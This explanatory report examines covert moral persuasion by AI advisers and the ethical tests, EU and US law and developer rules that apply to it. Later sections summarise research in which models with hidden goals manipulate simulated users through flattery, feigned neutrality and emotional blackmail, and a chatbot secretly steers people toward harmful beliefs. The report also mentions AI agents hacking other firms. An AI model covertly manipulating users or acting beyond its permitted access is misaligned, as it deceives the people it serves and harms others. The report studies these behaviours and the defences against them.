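Field evidence is most useful for checking whether laboratory conditions occur in real life. Experiments have found large immediate effects when people read advice before judging a moral question. The logs show that some people ask for verdicts on their own conduct and accept them with little resistance. The X experiment shows that AI can affect feelings about a group without any conversation, although the effect was smaller than many laboratory effects.

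These studies cover few of the evolved biases. Hostility between parties is related to in-group favouritism, but no field trial here tested omission bias, neglect of the number of victims or preference for the present. None of the trials measured whether people's behaviour became fairer.

The largest gap in the evidence is on whether moral skill decays without practice. The X experiment lasted only ten days. The survey's 39% figure measures feelings of dependence rather than loss of ability, and the people who rely on chatbots most may already have been unsure of their judgement. Anthropic keeps conversations for only a limited time, and even a complete archive would show only how people judge when they have help.

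A developer could fill part of this gap by inviting users to join a long-term study. Volunteers would judge a new set of dilemmas without AI every six months and let researchers link the results to how often they had asked AI for moral verdicts. Without random assignment, the study couldn't prove that AI caused any decline, but it could show whether the people who ask for the most verdicts are getting worse at judging dilemmas on their own.

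## Ethical tests, laws and developers' rules on persuasive AI

A company that wanted its chatbot to make people a little less partial to their own group would have to decide how openly to do it. Ethicists have proposed tests for persuasive technology since the 1990s. Laws now set some limits, mainly on influence that does serious harm, and the leading AI developers have written their own rules.

### Five tests for persuasive technology

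Daniel Berdichevsky and Erik Neuenschwander proposed an early test in *Toward an Ethics of Persuasive Technology* (1999). They argued that designers should never try to persuade people of anything they would not want to be persuaded of themselves. This rules out much cynical design, such as a betting app that its makers would not want to use, but it does not stop zealots. Someone who thinks everyone should give away half their income would welcome being persuaded of it, so they could pass the test while building a chatbot that pushes everyone else to do the same.

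The publicity test asks whether the people responsible for a method could openly defend it to those it affects. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein took it from the philosopher John Rawls and applied it to nudges, which steer people by changing how a choice is presented without forbidding any option. A canteen that puts fruit at eye level passes if it can tell customers that it does so to help them eat better, though it need not repeat this at every meal. Zealots find this test harder to pass because they have to defend their methods to people who disagree with them.

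Informed consent is stricter because each person must know about the influence and agree to it in advance. When asking everyone is impractical, a weaker requirement is that people can refuse the influence easily and lose little by doing so.

Ralph Hertwig and Till Grüne-Yanoff (2017) are more concerned with what remains after the influence stops. They contrast nudges with "boosts", which build a skill. Teaching doctors to turn percentages into whole numbers, as in Gigerenzer's breast cancer example, is a boost because they can use the method on the next test result. Boosts are also hard to deliver secretly, since the learner has to take part. Hertwig considers them safer when a policymaker doesn't know what people want or may not have their interests at heart, while nudges may suit people who lack the time or motivation to learn. Moral advice usually involves uncertainty about what people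 want. However, experiments with AI have so far had little success in building lasting skills.

### Three systems compared

Two of the systems are familiar: the AI moral adviser that the donor chose and the hiring firm's tool that silently reorders applicants. The third is a city water department's chatbot, which answers questions about bills and leaks. During a drought, the department instructs it to also encourage residents to use less water.

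| Test | Donor's adviser | Hiring tool | Water chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would its designers accept the same persuasion? | Probably | Only if they would let someone reorder their own lists | Probably |
| Could they defend the method openly? | Yes, if they publish its built-in values | Yes, if the firm announces the practice | Yes, if the city announces the instruction |
| Do people consent? | Yes, to what they know about | Not unless the firm asks | No, they came about a bill |
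| Can they refuse easily? | Yes | Not if the employer insists | Only if they can reach the department another way |
| Does it build a skill? | Only if it explains or questions | No | Only if it teaches people to find savings |

The donor's consent would not cover the adviser if the developer later rewrote its hidden instructions. The hiring manager's consent would be weaker still, because an employee may not feel free to say no.

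All five tests cover only the person being persuaded, not the applicants she turns away. If she could easily refuse every correction, the applicants would suffer the consequences. A better option than secret persuasion is for the firm to openly make a rule, for example that nobody sees the name of an applicant's university before the interview. Such a rule restricts her choice more than a nudge would, but she knows about it and can argue against it.

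The water chatbot could pass the publicity test by saying, "The city has asked me to help people save water." In the experiments by Costello and colleagues, announcing the aim did not clearly weaken persuasion. The city would fail the test if it told residents that 80% of their neighbours were saving water when the true figure was 55%, even if the exaggeration encouraged cooperation.

### The EU ban, condition by condition

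The European Union's AI Act bans certain uses of AI outright. Article 5(1)(a), as it stands in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act, covers anyone who markets or uses an AI system that meets all of these conditions:

1. It uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. Its objective or its effect is to distort people's behaviour materially.
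3. It does this by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise would not have.
4. The result causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

Breaking the ban can lead to a fine of €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* gives these high fines as one reason to read the prohibitions narrowly. The guidelines do not bind courts or companies, but they are the fullest official interpretation.

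Suppose a company secretly instructs its chatbot to favour distant strangers whenever users discuss giving. Over a year, the average user moves $10 of a planned $100 from a local youth club to malaria nets.

#### Technique

The company could well meet the first condition. The European Commission says manipulative techniques typically exploit cognitive biases or psychological weaknesses. Its examples of subliminal techniques include misdirection, which draws attention to one thing so that people overlook another. That description could also fit the silent reordering of applicants. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the original proposal covered only subliminal techniques, and amendments from the European Parliament led to the addition of manipulative and deceptive ones.

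#### Objective or effect

The ban can apply even if nobody intended the distortion. A chatbot may learn to manipulate from its training data, or because manipulative replies earned good ratings. The law therefore avoids the difficulty of applying definitions based on a manipulator's intentions to machines. The Commission makes an exception for incidental manipulation if the company has taken suitable precautions against harm.

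#### Distortion of behaviour

The impairment must be substantial, and authorities normally judge it by the likely effect on an average member of the group, though they can look at particular individuals if the manipulation is highly personalised. Redirecting a tenth of someone's donations would be hard to describe as a serious loss of their ability to decide, but if the chatbot has ten million such users, it will redirect $100 million. The guidelines count the number of people affected when assessing harm, but not when assessing whether each person's decision was distorted. Authorities may therefore never consider whether a small influence on a very large population is harmful.

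#### Significant harm

The main kinds of harm are physical, psychological, financial and economic. The youth clubs lose money, but the nets may save lives, and most donors would not consider themselves harmed. Similarly, in one of the Commission's own examples, a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking falls outside the ban because the discomfort is temporary and the health benefit outweighs it.

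That reasoning works for smoking because nearly everyone agrees that quitting is good for the smoker. People disagree about whether a moral shift is good, and to call one harmful, an authority would have to decide that the new view was worse than the old one. A gentle, well-meant shift is therefore probably still legal under Article 5(1)(a), even if the company hides it. The hiring tool is at greater legal risk, because overcorrection could deprive applicants of their livelihoods, and harm to third parties counts.

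#### Exploiting vulnerable people

Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban also requires material distortion of behaviour and significant harm, but the system need not impair a person's ability to make an informed decision. In-group favouritism is too widespread to count as such a vulnerability. Loneliness does not count either, because anyone may experience it, but exploiting it can fall under Article 5(1)(a).

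#### What remains permitted

The guidelines treat persuasion as lawful when a system explains its aims, gives accurate information and lets people weigh it. Consent can also make an unusual method acceptable, as in the Commission's example of a language course that uses subliminal techniques on learners who know about them and have freely agreed. A hiring firm that first asked its manager for consent would be in a similar position.

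The Act also exempts systems built solely for scientific research, but not the testing of AI products in real-world conditions. Researchers who wanted to repeat the undisclosed Reddit experiment therefore could not assume that the research exemption would cover them.

### The position in late 2026

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 without changing the wording of these two bans. The amendment added prohibitions on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. These apply from 2 December 2026, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

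The amendments matter more for the hiring tool. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that duties such as risk management and human oversight will now start on 2 December 2027 instead of in August 2026 for many high-risk systems, including recruitment software. Another amendment lets developers process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, under strict conditions when they need it to detect and correct bias. This could help an auditor find out whether the tool had overcorrected.

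Under an existing ban, employers may not use AI to infer emotions at work except for medical or safety reasons. One of the philosophers' designs, a "moral environment monitor", would probably break this rule if it read the manager's anger from her face or voice before she judged applications. The donor could still use one at home.

Enforcement has so far focused on dangers other than manipulation. McNeil (2026), in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, reports that the EU's AI Office was adding 38 staff to monitor AI companies, and that the Commission includes "harmful manipulation" among the systemic risks. But the case that Euronews calls the first enforcement test concerns OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents hacked other firms (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*,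 reports that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers that case.

Companies must also tell people when they are talking to a chatbot. Labelling an adviser as AI does not show what someone has instructed it to promote. In several experiments, people followed moral advice about equally whether they thought it came from a machine or a person.

Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, may be better suited to small effects on many people, because it requires very large services to assess and reduce the risks they pose to society as a whole. In August 2026, ChatGPT became the first chatbot on the EU's list of digital services subject to closer scrutiny (BNN Bloomberg, *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules*, 2026). A risk assessment could cover the $100 million in redirected donations without having to show that any one donor was seriously impaired.

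### What US consumer law can reach

The United States has no general ban like Article 5. Its broadest tool is the Federal Trade Commission Act, which forbids unfair or deceptive commercial practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh.

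If the company with the hidden instruction advertised its chatbot as impartial, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could act against that claim without proving that anyone lost money. If the company promised nothing about impartiality, the FTC would have a harder case. It might argue that the silence was misleading, but a charge of unfairness would require a substantial injury, which is much the same obstacle as under the EU ban. US law would therefore be easier to use against a false claim about the chatbot than against the influence itself. European consumer law could be used in a similar way, since it has no threshold of significant harm.

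The firm that bought the tool is a customer, even though the hiring manager isn't a consumer, and the FTC can pursue false claims that software is free of bias. It did so in 2024 against IntelliVision, a maker of facial recognition software. A law about commerce doesn't fit the water department well.

US states have concentrated on companion chatbots, which people use for emotional connection. Mills (2026), in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*, lists laws in California, New York and Connecticut, and notes that California's lets individuals sue without waiting for a regulator. These laws respond to emotional dependence and self-harm, so they might not cover a moral adviser that changed people's views without becoming their companion.

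### What the developers commit to

Developers' own rules can cover influence that the law permits. OpenAI sets out how its models should behave in its Model Spec, and Anthropic does so in a constitution, which it rewrote in January 2026. Google DeepMind's closest equivalent on manipulation is its Frontier Safety Framework, which has covered the subject since September 2025. Google also publishes guidelines for its Gemini app.

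| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google and Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral questions | Take an objective point of view by default and describe the significant positions fairly | Give balanced information on contested questions and usually keep opinions on divisive issues private | Present several views on contested subjects unless the user asks for one |
| User autonomy | Help users reach their own conclusions, without an agenda of the model's own | Encourage independent thinking over reliance on Claude | Follow the user's directions within safety limits |
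| Manipulation | Do not steer users through pressure, concealment or selective emphasis | Do not exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass reasoning | Test for the ability to change beliefs and behaviour enough to cause severe harm, and add safeguards |

Anthropic's constitution for Claude contains a version of the publicity test. If Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, it should take this as a sign that something has gone wrong. The constitution also warns that a model that talks to so many people could have an outsized effect by nudging them towards its own views. Both points would count against the hidden bias in favour of distant strangers, however good the cause.

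OpenAI's rule against steering mainly targets the model's own agendas, so it applies less clearly when a business supplies the agenda. A separate OpenAI rule forbids manipulating the political views of particular people or groups, but allows general political persuasion. Anthropic lets businesses that deploy Claude adjust many of its defaults, but forbids them from having it manipulate users against the users' interests. This leaves some doubt about whether the ban applies to a business that sincerely believes it is acting in users' interests.

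The Frontier Safety Framework covers models powerful enough to cause severe harm, so a mild moral bias would fall far below its threshold. OpenAI and Anthropic instead describe how a model should behave in each conversation, which covers more cases but is harder to enforce. Published rules are evidence of what developers want, but only testing can show whether models follow them. In experiments by Costello and colleagues, some leading models still promoted conspiracy theories when instructed to.

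### Testing models with CogManip

Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CogManip*, built such a test. It contains 1,000 scenarios, with 200 in each of five areas: emotional support, life planning, consumer advice, public issues, and decisions where the rules are unclear. The procedure has three steps:

1. The tested model plays an assistant with a hidden goal and talks for four turns with GPT-4o, which plays a user with particular weaknesses.
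2. In each turn, the model writes out its strategy, which the simulated user cannot see, and then its reply.
3. Another copy of GPT-4o reads both and scores 15 manipulative strategies from 0 to 10, for a maximum total of 150. It also rates how well the user kept an independent judgement.

Of the 13 models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged above 30 points. GPT-5.4 scored clearly lower despite being among the most capable, so more capable models are not necessarily more manipulative. The most common strategies were flattery, pretending to agree with the user's aims and pretending to be neutral. No model flatly denied facts the user had described.

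Yue and colleagues also found that telling DeepSeek-V3.2 to be objective and respect the user's autonomy lowered its score for encouraging dependence by 1.41 points and its score for emotional blackmail by 1.03. Telling it to pursue a particular outcome raised these scores by 0.70 and 0.36, respectively. The same changes in instructions had almost no effect on how well GPT-5.4's simulated users resisted. An inspector would therefore need to test a product with its actual system prompt, since the underlying model may behave quite differently without it.

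The scores do not measure how often these models manipulate people in ordinary use. The standard instructions described each model as a "dialogue-guiding AI", gave it a hidden goal, listed the user's weaknesses and forbade it to mention that it was guiding anyone, so the task itself required some concealment. The judge was also told not to give a zero lightly, and to count even one superfluous sentence of empathy if the model had planned it.

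The AI judge is also not a close substitute for people. Human annotators scored 1,680 of the conversations, and after adjustment for their different scoring habits, their scores had a correlation of 0.459 with the judge's, which means the judge's scores accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in theirs. That correlation is too weak to justify using the judge to decide whether a company has broken a rule, though Yue and colleagues treat it as strong support for the judge.

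The effect on users is even less certain, because the simulated user was instructed to waver 30% to 60% of the time when the assistant targeted a weakness. Oddly, the simulated user resisted slightly better when the assistant feigned neutrality. Feigned neutrality may be harmless, or it may influence people in ways this measure doesn't capture.

A test for hidden moral steering could be simpler. An auditor could put several hundred dilemmas to a product with and without its system prompt, varying the order of the arguments and the user's starting opinion. If the prompt raised the share of answers that recommended helping distant strangers from 50% to 58%, the auditor would have found the steering without having to decide whether it was manipulation. The company could then explain it to users or remove it.

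### Warning users with DISARM

Tests before release can't protect someone a chatbot is already manipulating. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) designed an interface that exposes manipulation during a conversation. After the third reply, a notice warns the user that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a small tag under each suspect reply labels the pressure as emotional, cognitive or social. Clicking on the reply highlights the manipulative phrase and explains the tactic and the hidden aim it may serve.

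The researchers randomly assigned 488 Americans to use a chatbot with or without these warnings. The chatbot, based on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, secretly pushed everyone towards a harmful belief. For example, it encouraged people who asked about managing money to take big risks. On a 0–100 scale, beliefs moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's aim without the warnings and 3.3 points with them (*d* = 0.50). People who saw the warnings also trusted the chatbot's intentions less, rating them 3.5 out of 7 compared with 5.0.

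The 12-point difference is good evidence that warnings can work. The 78% relative reduction is less exact, because participants discussed beliefs they had initially rated low, so regression to the mean may have caused some of the movement in both groups. More importantly, nobody in the experiment used an honest chatbot, and the same warnings might have made people reject good advice just as firmly. A useful interface must not make people reject sound advice, so the next experiment should include an honest adviser and some false alarms.

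DISARM also had access to the chatbot's own plan for each reply, which revealed the tactic the chatbot was using and which an ordinary user would not have. Smith and colleagues tried to detect tactics from the text alone, but gave up that approach because two of the researchers agreed only moderately and a language model's labels hardly matched theirs. For now, a tool like DISARM would depend on information that a manipulative company has good reason to withhold.

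Even when they could see the tags, users offered no resistance in 40.5% of their messages. They challenged the chatbot's motives in fewer than 5%, and more often disputed its arguments or asked for other options. An AI adviser that responds well to requests for alternatives may therefore protect more people than one that responds only to accusations.

### The objection that no adviser can be neutral

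Critics can argue that rules against steering are impossible to follow, because every adviser has to choose which facts to mention, what to call them and where to stop. Listing the case for each charity at equal length implies that the choice between one child and twenty is open, which a utilitarian would deny. Declining to give an opinion leaves the donor with the view he already had, including his biases. Tennant and colleagues found that even changing the order of two reasons could reverse a model's recommendation.

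On this view, claiming to be neutral also makes matters worse by hiding the influence. There is some evidence for this from the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, in which people who saw an adviser as objective were influenced more.

The objection succeeds against advisers that claim to have no standpoint, but it does not show that all standpoints are equally hidden or that developers can do nothing about them. A reader who knows a newspaper's leanings can buy a second paper. Similarly, a developer can publish its adviser's instructions, state the moral assumptions behind an answer, and offer the best case from another tradition. It can also test for and remove influences that nobody would defend, such as the effect of the order in which reasons are presented.

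Someone still has to decide which views an AI adviser should include. An adviser that leaves out the defence of slavery is making a moral judgement, and a sound one. When a company is open about such judgements instead of presenting its selection as neutral, people can see and contest them.

Disclosure also has to take a form that people will read. In the interviews that shaped DISARM, participants mostly ignored a detailed panel beside the conversation but read the short tags under each reply. Publishing a long system prompt would help journalists and auditors more than it would help the donor. A line above the recommendation saying that it counts everyone equally would help him more, along with a button that shows what someone who doesn't count everyone equally would recommend.
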